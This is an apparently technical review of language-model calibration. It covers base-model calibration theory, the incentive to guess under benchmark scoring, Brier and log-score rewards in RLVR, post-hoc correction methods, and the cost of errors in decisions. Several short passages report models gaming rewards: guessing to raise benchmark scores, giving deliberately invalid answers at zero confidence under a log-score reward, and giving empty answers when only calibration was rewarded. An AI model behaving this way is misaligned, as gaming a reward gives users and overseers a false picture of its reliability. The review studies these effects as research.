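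Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove that the adjustment is simple to carry out if the model can predict its own answer as it writes. They assume, but don't prove, that pretraining finds such easy improvements. They therefore expect a model to be calibrated when it was trained with the ordinary next-token loss and can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the right answer.

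They tested this in more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including ones with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a full sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

Step-by-step reasoning broke the pattern on the maths problems and made base models underconfident. If a model reaches the correct result in 60% of its attempts and scatters the rest over many different mistakes, the most common answer will almost always be right. Confidence in that answer, measured as the share of attempts that give it, is 0.60, while its accuracy is close to 1, a gap of about 0.40. Someone who takes the most common answer from 50 attempts can therefore trust it more than the agreement suggests, but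 a single attempt still has only a 60% chance of being right, so 0.60 is accurate for anyone who reads just one.

The proposed reason is that a model cannot predict the result of a calculation it has not yet done. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, which final answers each model would give. The add-ons did poorly mainly when the model reasoned before answering, and those answers were also the poorly calibrated ones. With only 15 results, this mostly repeats the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. The one informative exception was the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which involved no reasoning but were both hard to predict and poorly calibrated.

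The other condition is training with the next-token loss, which RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not use, so the theory neither predicts calibration after them nor rules it out. In the experiments, many aligned models were overconfident in every style of answer. The DPO version of Mistral 7B was much worse calibrated than the base and SFT versions. SFT keeps the next-token loss, but the theory covers only questions like those in the training data, so it is compatible with the poorer calibration that Zhu and colleagues found when they tested instruction-tuned models on other tasks.

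### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, so it scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false statements persist through post-training because developers tune models to do well on such benchmarks.

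Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it answers "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 wrong answers. In a small real example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

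Deducting points for errors would change the incentive. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - k(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p > k/(1+k)$. A 1-point penalty makes guessing worthwhile only above 50%, and a 9-point penalty only above 90%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this compatible with their own proposal to print a calibration score beside every benchmark result.

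Factors other than the incentive to guess affect how often models make false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds, such as conspiracy theories. Guessing also differs from overconfidence. A model that answers every question can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that guesses given 10% confidence are right 10% of the time.

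RLVR uses the same scoring rule as a training reward. Suppose three possible answers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being right. A model that gives each answer with exactly those probabilities gets an average reward of $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$, while one that always gives the first gets 0.5. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the most likely answer on every attempt. Confidence measured by how often the model repeats an answer would then be 1.0, with an accuracy of 0.5. A penalty for drifting from the starting model would limit this effect, but recent RLVR experiments often leave it out.

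The reward in RLVR does not depend on the confidence a model states after its answer, so the model gets the same reward for the same answer whether it states 5% or 100%. Any change in stated confidence during training is therefore a side effect.

### Adding a reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term that does depend on the stated number. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the confidence the model states. The reward is

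$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

which is the usual point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the last term is smallest at $q = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its actual chance of being right. With $p = 0.6$, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. When $q = p$, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Guessing still gets a higher average reward than not answering, but the model does best to state low confidence when it guesses.

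The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, with its best value at $q = p$, but using it in place of the Brier score would favor deliberately wrong answers on hard questions. An honest model would get an average reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get exactly 0.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task, where a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer at confidence 0 nearly every time, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

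For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack facts it needed to answer. They repeated the comparison with maths problems and with two other models. "Other tasks" in the table is an average over five or six question sets the model had not trained on.

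| Model and training task | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RLVR | ECE before | ECE after RLVR | ECE with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | Same task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Same task | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Other tasks | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
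| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, HotpotQA | Same task | 16.4% | 61.7% | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| | Other tasks | 47.8% | 50.8% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | Same task | 61.1% | 62.7% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| | Other tasks | 62.8% | 65.5% | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

The Brier term lowered ECE in every row, and accuracy on the training task stayed within one percentage point of ordinary RLVR. It also made the confidence more informative, raising AUROC in the first experiment from 0.50 with ordinary RLVR to 0.69. However, an ECE of around 0.2 on other tasks is still a large error.

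The comparison slightly favours the Brier model, because it wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number and the RLVR model did not. Damani and colleagues found that removing the analysis raised the Brier model's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while asking the RLVR model for one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounts for most of the difference in ECE.

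They also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which removes the incentive to make guesses that are probably wrong. When they later asked that model for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on other tasks, better than RLVR but much worse than the Brier version. Learning when to abstain involves only one threshold, so it does little to teach the difference between 60% and 90%. Rewarding calibration alone was worse still, because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

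### Does training with verifiable rewards help or harm?

Damani and colleagues' table shows mixed effects of ordinary reinforcement learning on calibration, although they conclude that it hurts. After RLVR, ECE fell on the training task for three of the four runs. On other tasks, it rose for both Qwen2.5 runs and hardly changed for OLMo 2 and Qwen3. ECE fell only where accuracy rose by more than 15 percentage points.

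Changes in accuracy explain most of this. If Qwen2.5 was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on HotpotQA rose from about 0.93 before RLVR to 1.00 after it. Accuracy rose more, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. On other tasks, confidence rose by about the same amount but accuracy stayed the same, so the gap grew.

In the Qwen3 experiments in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, RLVR lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons, from an average of 0.18 to 0.13, again because accuracy rose, from 80% to 86%. Mean confidence, measured as the probability of the final answer token, was about 0.98 before RLVR and 0.99 after. RLVR can therefore leave token-probability confidence, as well as stated confidence, close to the maximum.

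An easy test can hide this overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, where all of Damani and colleagues' models were right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model's usual stated confidence of 85% to 100% looked well calibrated. Averaged over the six unfamiliar tests, its answers with a stated confidence of 80% to 90% were right only about 30% of the time. The gap in that bin, roughly 0.55, is larger than the ECE of 0.46, although the bin held few answers.

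Other research on reasoning models has mixed results. Damani and colleagues cite two examples. Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that slow reasoning can improve stated confidence, while Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) found that training for reasoning often makes models worse at declining questions they can't answer. Both findings can be true, because letting a model reason about its uncertainty differs from rewarding it only for right answers.

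Reasoning before answering is partly why token probabilities are overconfident. Once a model has written that the answer must be B, it is almost certain to give B as its answer, even if the argument was doubtful. When the Qwen3 models answered each training question 64 times before any fine-tuning, the final token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the replies, depending on the model and task. RLVR can only make some of a model's existing replies more likely, so it had almost no moderately confident replies to reinforce.

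Small differences among these near-certain probabilities may still help to rank answers on some tasks. In Damani and colleagues' first experiment, the average token probability of the RLVR model's answers had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence after training with the Brier term. On maths problems the AUROC was only 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

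## How far can the error be reduced?

Several correction methods reduce an aligned model's ECE to between 0.02 and 0.06 if the new questions resemble those used to make the correction. Far fewer studies measure MCE, but in those that do, it usually falls by at least half on multiple-choice questions, to between 0.05 and 0.18. The methods differ mainly in whether they need labelled answers, the base model or further training.

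One of the simplest ways to try to reduce the error is to present an answer as if the user had written it, which takes only a new prompt. Huang and colleagues tried five other defences on the Llama 3 8B assistant, including voting over ten samples and a second turn in which the model checks its answer. No setting that kept at least 97% of the right answers removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. An instruction to express uncertainty removed 5.6% of the confident errors but lost more than a third of the right answers.

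### Correcting confidence with labelled answers

Temperature scaling divides each raw score by a fitted number $T$, so that an option $j$ with the score $z_j$ gets the probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the four options of a question the scores 1, 5, 3 and 0:

| Option | Score | Probability, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
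| B | 5 | 0.862 | 0.631 | 0.442 |
| C | 3 | 0.117 | 0.232 | 0.268 |
| D | 0 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.127 |

The answer stays B at every temperature, so accuracy cannot change. To choose $T$, a researcher takes questions with known answers and usually finds the value that makes those answers most probable overall.

One number can't repair gaps that differ across the confidence scale. Take a model that answers two-option questions, half of them with confidence 0.95 and half with 0.70. It is overconfident in the first half and slightly underconfident in the second. A temperature of 2.12 corrects the overconfident half exactly:

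| Confidence before | Accuracy | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but MCE is still 0.15, and the largest gap is now in the other half. A temperature of about 1.36 gives the lowest MCE, with a gap of about 0.10 in both halves.

Temperature scaling lowers MCE in practice. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with temperature scaling on MMLU. Using labelled answers, temperature scaling cut the MCE of three aligned models by 65% to 74%.

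Matrix scaling is more flexible. It multiplies the logarithms of the four option probabilities by a 4-by-4 matrix and adds an offset for each option:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b).$$

Temperature scaling is the special case in which $W$ has $1/T$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $b$ is zero. With its 20 adjustable numbers, matrix scaling can also correct a bias towards a particular letter and change which option has the highest probability.

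Sahoo fitted these numbers on 200 labelled MMLU questions and tested them on the other 800. MCE fell from 0.279 to 0.140 for the untouched copy of Qwen3-8B and from 0.254 to 0.098 for the copy he had rewarded for agreeing with mistakes. ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.060 and from 0.107 to 0.042, respectively, and accuracy rose by 1.5 and 3.0 percentage points.

The fall in MCE is too large to be noise, but the final values are hard to distinguish from zero. With eleven bins of about 73 answers each and accuracy near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average MCE of about 0.11, and its MCE would reach 0.14 about one time in six. Noise could also explain the evidence for Sahoo's claim that sycophancy training leaves miscalibration that matrix scaling can't remove. The claim rests on an ECE of 0.042, against 0.037 for the neutral copy, but noise alone would produce about 0.05. The untouched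 copy ended up with the highest ECE of the three.

Matrix scaling also needs enough labelled questions to fit its 20 parameters. With only 50, the neutral copy's ECE after correction was 0.108, slightly worse than its uncorrected 0.099 on the full set. For both fine-tuned copies, ECE was lowest with the 200 labelled questions Sahoo used for his main results, so those results probably overstate the benefit of the correction slightly.

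Neither kind of scaling guarantees a low MCE. Histogram binning does, but it leaves the model with only a few different confidences.

### Using the base model in place of labels

Labelled answers can be expensive, but the base model's confidence is often well calibrated and may serve as a free substitute. Methods that use it require the base model's weights, so they can't be applied to most commercial chatbots.

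BaseCal, the method of Tan and colleagues, has two forms. The first computes confidence from the probabilities the base model assigns to the tokens of the aligned model's answer, which requires running a second model for every answer. The second trains a linear map from the aligned model's final internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer to the result. Training the map requires questions but no correct answers, and using it adds almost no computation.

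Over five question sets and three aligned models, average ECE was 0.370 without correction, 0.164 with the second model and 0.186 with the linear map. The linear map's strong performance suggests that alignment leaves much of the information about confidence intact inside the model. Tan and colleagues also report Brier scores, but not MCE.

BaseCal inherits the base model's mistakes. On the three harder sets of free-text questions, it left ECE between 0.16 and 0.32 with the second model, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.13. On MMLU, where base models are better calibrated, BaseCal reached 0.04 to 0.05 and beat temperature scaling for two of the three models.

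Another approach keeps temperature scaling but fits $T$ to bring the aligned model's probabilities close to the base model's. Questions on which the two models choose different answers distort this fit. Suppose there are two options, and the aligned model gives B a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.30. Raising the temperature can lower B's probability towards 0.50 but never below it, so the best match is an infinite temperature. Enough questions like this push the shared temperature too high and make the model underconfident on the rest.

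DACA, the method in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, drops every question on which the aligned model and its base model disagree. This discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a median disagreement rate of 28.9% on medical exam questions and 46.7% on maths problems. When the researchers put some of these questions back, ECE improved until about half of them were included, then got worse.

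SupportCal therefore weights each disputed question. It divides the base model's probability for the aligned model's answer by its probability for its own top answer, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in one to four other base models. If the aligned model answers B, and the base model gives B 0.40 and its top answer 0.50, the ratio is 0.80. If the ratio averages 0.90 in the other models, the question gets a weight of 0.72. If the base model gives B 0.03 and its top answer 0.90, the weight is at most 0.03. Questions on which the models agree keep a weight of 1.

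| Average ECE | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, 12 models | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Maths problems, 7 models | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

Fitting a temperature to the base model without the weights gives most of the improvement, and adding the weights helps consistently. On maths problems, averaging a model's probabilities over different orders of the options did better than SupportCal for three of the seven models. This method needs no base model, but it takes several runs per question. Luo, Lin and colleagues did not measure MCE or test temperature scaling with labels, so how these methods compare with a supervised correction is unknown.

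DiCal, which Luo, Wang and colleagues called Dual-Align in the first version of their paper, compares the two models' intermediate layers as well as their final probabilities, but still produces a single temperature. When the models give the same answer, their layers develop it in much the same way, and only the final confidence is inflated. When their answers differ, their probabilities diverge sharply at some intermediate layer. For these questions, DiCal puts less weight on matching the final probabilities and more on finding a temperature that makes each model's support for its answer spread similarly over the layers after the split.

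The first version of the paper gives both errors on MMLU:

| Model | Measure | Uncorrected | DACA | DiCal | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| | MCE | 0.186 | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ECE | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| | MCE | 0.324 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ECE | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
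| | MCE | 0.582 | 0.352 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

For the Qwen and Gemma models, DiCal and temperature scaling with labels give almost identical errors, very probably because their temperatures are almost the same. If so, labels would add little for these models, and the remaining MCE would be noise plus the error that this temperature cannot remove. The noise is considerable for Gemma, whose corrected MCE varied by about 0.09 between runs.

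On Qwen2.5 14B, DACA has a lower MCE than DiCal but twice the ECE, so the choice between them depends on whether worst-case or average error matters more. This contradicts the paper's description of DiCal as the best method without labels on every measure.

DiCal probably also doesn't need to find the split separately for each question. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 0.028, against 0.024 for the full method. The paper reports 0.029 for the full method elsewhere, so the difference is within the variation between runs.

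### Retraining the model

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four poorly calibrated models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers, computing the loss only on the answer letter. They call this calibration-aware fine-tuning. It brought ECE down from between 14.2% and 20.1% to between 2.4% and 6.5% on new questions from the same three sources. They also tested the models on school science questions, which the training had not included:

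| Model | Same sources: aligned | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuned | School science: aligned | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu version | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

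Fine-tuning gives a lower error than temperature scaling for all four models on the familiar sources, but for only two on school science. When Xiao and colleagues averaged the error over all four answer letters, however, temperature scaling had the lower error for every model on the familiar sources. They do not report MCE. Fine-tuning hardly changed how well the models did in comparisons of chat responses, so it doesn't seem to undo the alignment.

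Xiao and colleagues credit the improvement to knowledge of the subject. A simpler explanation is that the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match its accuracy, so training on the right kind of questions restores the calibration that preference training distorted. Xie and colleagues make that argument and propose a round of SFT on the model's own outputs after reinforcement learning. In their experiments, SFT lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034.

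Accuracy and calibration conflict above a threshold $a^*$, which Xiao and colleagues define as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model whose accuracy $a$ is below this threshold is in the "calibratable" regime. It can in principle be perfectly calibrated, and after reasonable training its ECE should not exceed $2(a^* - a)$. Some error is unavoidable for models above the threshold, in the "non-calibratable" regime. For example, if the threshold is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy should have an ECE between 0 and 0.20 after such training. A model with 70% accuracy has the same upper limit but cannot reach zero.

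The second half of this claim follows from the definition of $a^*$, and nobody knows how to calculate this threshold for a real model. The threshold also doesn't limit how far a later correction can reduce the error, because replacing each confidence in a top answer with the accuracy observed at that confidence level removes the error whatever the model's accuracy is. The threshold can therefore only describe what a particular network learns without such a correction.

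To illustrate the non-calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues also trained the models on the text of the questions and added a penalty for calibration error. The Tülu model's accuracy on the familiar sources rose from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090. A gain of 21 points is surprisingly large for training on 3,000 exam questions. On school science, the model's accuracy was 80%, the same as after the plain fine-tuning. Overlap between the training and test questions might explain this pattern, in which case the trade-off between accuracy and calibration comes partly from memorization.

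Leng and colleagues change preference training itself, in two ways. PPO-M, the version that lowered ECE in all 24 of their comparisons, retrains the reward model to favour high ratings on preferred responses and low ratings on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If $r$ is the score of a response, $\bar r$ a running average of recent scores and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the model receives

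$$r + w\,(r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A response one point above average gains $w/2$ by stating full confidence, and a response one point below average loses $w/2$. Leng and colleagues report that this also lowers ECE and keeps performance close to that of ordinary PPO.

PPO-C gives the model no incentive to state a confidence in the middle of the scale. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the expected reward is highest at $s = 1$ when the expected score is above average and at $s = 0$ otherwise. A reward based on the Brier score avoids this. The score $r$ also measures what people prefer, which isn't always what is true. Leng and colleagues report ECE and AUROC for both methods but not MCE, so a large error in the middle of the scale could go unnoticed.

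The ceiling that Huang and colleagues put on the gap in DPO changes the loss for a pair to

$$-\ln \sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M)\bigr), \qquad M = 3.8\, e^{-H/\ln V},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's next-token probabilities and $V$ the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches $M$, widening the gap earns nothing. The ceiling is lower when the starting model is unsure, but not by much. For Qwen3 8B, whose entropy of 1.65 the paper calls high, it is still about 3.3.

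A ceiling this high has little effect in a short run, because the slope of the ordinary DPO loss has already dropped to about 4% of its starting value by the time $\beta\Delta$ reaches 3.8. This is consistent with the results for the Mistral 7B assistant, where the effect was tiny after one pass through the data but confident errors fell by 35.3% after eight. Starting from two models that had only been through SFT, one pass cut confident errors by 5.3% and 10.8%.

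Even with the ceiling, ECE kept rising, from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 after ten without it. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence after ten passes was 0.84 either way, so all of that difference comes from accuracy, which stayed at 47.6% with the ceiling and fell to 42.9% without it. The ceiling prevents some of the damage from prolonged training but doesn't restore calibration, and Huang and colleagues do not report its effect on MCE.

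### Do the repairs hold on new questions?

A correction fitted on labeled questions reflects the model's accuracy on those questions. Suppose temperature scaling lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.80 because the model was right on 80% of the answers it gave with that confidence. On a harder subject, where only half of such answers are right, the corrected confidence is still too high by 0.30.

Tan and colleagues fitted each correction for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of free-text questions and applied it to another. With temperature scaling, ECE was on average 0.089 higher on the new questions than on those used for fitting, while with BaseCal's linear map it barely changed. Before the switch, however, average ECE on these four sets was about 0.06 with temperature scaling and about 0.20 with BaseCal. So although the paper concludes that temperature scaling fails to generalize and BaseCal succeeds,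 temperature scaling probably still had a slightly lower ECE on the new questions, between 0.15 and 0.18.

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. They then tested whether this ability carried over to new topics. Before training, the models' stated predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with the actual probabilities. After training, a small predictor attached to each model reached 0.73, though part of the increase may come from replacing stated numbers with this predictor.

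Yax and colleagues then asked what the predictions reflected. One candidate was consistency, which they define as $1 - H/\ln K$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $K$ options. Consistency is 1 when the model would always give the same answer and 0 when it gives every option the same probability. A model can be consistent but wrong, for example if it gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, which makes its consistency 0.88.

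On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions tracked correctness more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5 9B, they had a correlation of 0.99 with correctness and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with correctness (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also tracked consistency instead when tested on science or medicine. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction came to consistency.

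These correlations do not directly give an ECE or an MCE. A prediction based on consistency can be perfectly calibrated. If 80% of the answers that a model would always repeat are right, then 0.80 is a fair confidence for all of them, including the wrong ones. But that 80% holds for one subject, so the learned confidence has the same weakness as a fitted temperature. On other subjects, it may still rank answers usefully while its values drift from the true accuracy.

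Some newer methods deliberately use consistency to estimate confidence. *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* samples a reasoning model many times on unlabelled questions and trains a small predictor to estimate how well the answers agree. The predictor can then assign a confidence to a single response, but it will give high confidence to an error that the model repeats every time. Such errors are common in aligned models. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of those errors recurred repeatedly with the same wrong name.

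## What does an error of a given size mean for someone relying on the model?

The maximum calibration error (MCE) limits how far accuracy can fall below confidence. If the true MCE is $\varepsilon$, the answers in a bin with mean confidence $c$ are right at least $c - \varepsilon$ of the time. At a confidence of 0.95, a calibrated model gets 5% of its answers wrong, while a model with an MCE of 0.25 could get up to 30% wrong. This limit is guaranteed only for the true MCE, and an estimate from 1,000 answers can be off by 0.1 or more.

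The harm this does depends on what a mistake costs and what the user could do instead of trusting the answer.

### Accepting answers above a threshold

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer customers' questions. The firm either sends each answer automatically or passes it to an employee, who always gets it right. The employee's time costs £10 per answer, and sending a wrong answer costs £100. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, sending it costs $100(1-p)$ pounds on average, which is less than £10 when $p$ is above 0.90.

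*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the Chow threshold. With rewards $R$ for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, it pays to answer when $p$ is above

$$p^* = \frac{R_{\text{none}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

The firm's rewards are 0, −100 and −10, so $p^* = 90/100 = 0.90$.

Now suppose that 600 of 1,000 answers have confidence above 0.90, with an average of 0.95, and the firm sends them out. Checking these 600 by hand would have cost £6,000. The table gives the worst that each MCE allows:

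| True MCE | Lowest accuracy of the 600 | Most wrong answers | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 30 | £3,000 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 60 | £6,000 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 180 | £18,000 |
| 0.60 | 35% | 390 | £39,000 |

With an MCE of 0.05, the firm can at worst break even, but with 0.25 it could pay three times what it would pay to check every answer. Well-supported gaps in recent capable models are mostly between 0.15 and 0.30, so the third row describes a realistic risk. Published values near 0.60 often come from a handful of answers.

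Raising the confidence threshold helps only if the MCE is small. To be sure that 90% of the accepted answers are right, the firm needs a threshold of at least $0.90 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the MCE. That is 0.95 for an MCE of 0.05, but no threshold is high enough if the MCE is above 0.10, because confidence cannot exceed 1. The MCE alone can justify automatic acceptance only if a mistake costs less than $1/\varepsilon$ times as much as a check. This limit is 20 times for an MCE of 0.05, 4 times for 0.25 and about 1.7 times for 0.60.

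These limits are pessimistic because they assume that every accepted answer comes from the bin with the largest gap. If that gap is at a confidence of 0.40, the firm's rule may still work well.

### From calibration error to money lost

The average loss has a limit too. If the firm treats confidence as the probability of being right, it makes the wrong choice only when confidence and true accuracy are on opposite sides of 0.90. The loss on that answer is then at most the gap between the two times the £100 cost of a mistake. Averaged over all answers, the loss is at most the ECE times £100, provided that the ECE compares accuracy with confidence at each exact confidence value. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that ECE limits the loss in this way for every decision with bounded payoffs, but only loosely.

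The loss from miscalibration can be well below the limit implied by the calibration error, as an example adapted from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) shows. A model has confidence 0.4 in half its answers and 0.6 in the other half, and is right 20% and 80% of the time. Its ECE and MCE are both 0.20, so if a mistake costs a firm £100, the loss could be up to £20 per answer. If a check costs £50, the firm should check answers that have less than a 0.50 chance of being right. It loses nothing from the miscalibration, because the model's confidence puts both groups on the correct side of that threshold. If a check costs £30, the threshold rises to 0.70. The firm then checks the answers at 0.6, although sending them out unchecked would have cost only £20 each on average. It loses £10 on half its answers, or £5 per answer overall. The paper therefore proposes measuring calibration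 error by the payoff people lose when they trust the model's confidence.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, argue that ECE is useful for decisions but often impossible to estimate from data, while a newer measure, the distance from calibration, can be estimated but is not useful for decisions. They propose checking calibration over whole intervals of confidence, which suits the firm because its rule depends on one interval, everything above 0.90. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) continues this work with another measure designed to be both useful for decisions and possible to estimate.

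### Accuracy above 95% confidence

The counts that Huang and colleagues published for their five pairs of models show what happens to a real threshold. They list how many answers had at least 95% confidence and how many of those were right, which gives the accuracy that a user with this threshold would see:

| Model | Answers above the threshold, base | Aligned | Share of them right, base | Aligned |
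|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 25% | 96.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9% | 31% | 97.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 25% | 97.4% | 89.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 8% | 24% | 96.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 13% | 40% | 96.3% | 76.5% |

The threshold works as intended with the base models, and 3% to 4% of the accepted answers are wrong. With the aligned models, between 11% and 26% are wrong. At the firm's prices, every aligned model would cost more than checking the same answers by hand, although the difference is small for two of them.

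The aligned models also give far more answers confident enough to accept, and the savings from these can outweigh the extra mistakes when each mistake costs little. Over the whole test of about 22,000 questions, accepting confident answers would save the firm about £10,600 with the Llama base model and lose it about £3,700 with the aligned version. If a mistake cost £30 instead of £100, the base model would save £13,300 and the aligned version £38,000, even though the aligned version is less well calibrated.

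The exact percentages are uncertain. In a separate breakdown by question set, which cannot come from the same runs, the aligned models are right on 79% to 97% of answers above the confidence threshold, and the base models on 98% or more. Alignment lowers the accuracy of confident answers in both sets of results, but by less in the breakdown.

Most of the aligned Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error comes from answers with confidence below the threshold, only 31% of which were right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence in those answers was about 63%. A user who accepts only the most confident answers would therefore see much less of this error than one who accepts any answer with confidence above 50%.

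### What MCE leaves out

MCE does not show how many answers are in the worst bin. A gap of 0.60 in a bin of five answers means three more mistakes than the confidence implied, while a gap of 0.10 in a bin of 800 means 80 more. Someone choosing between two models on MCE alone could easily pick the one that makes a larger number of confident mistakes.

The MCE can also hide groups of users or questions for whom confidence is much less reliable. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in every answer, and is right 97% of the time for nine users in ten but 77% of the time for the tenth. Its overall accuracy is 95%, so its MCE is zero, but the last group gets more than four times as many wrong answers as 95% confidence implies. The separate breakdown from Huang and colleagues contains a milder case. Among answers that would pass a filter requiring at least 95% confidence, the aligned Mistral 7B was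 right on 91% of general trivia questions but on only 79% of questions from PopQA, which has many obscure facts.

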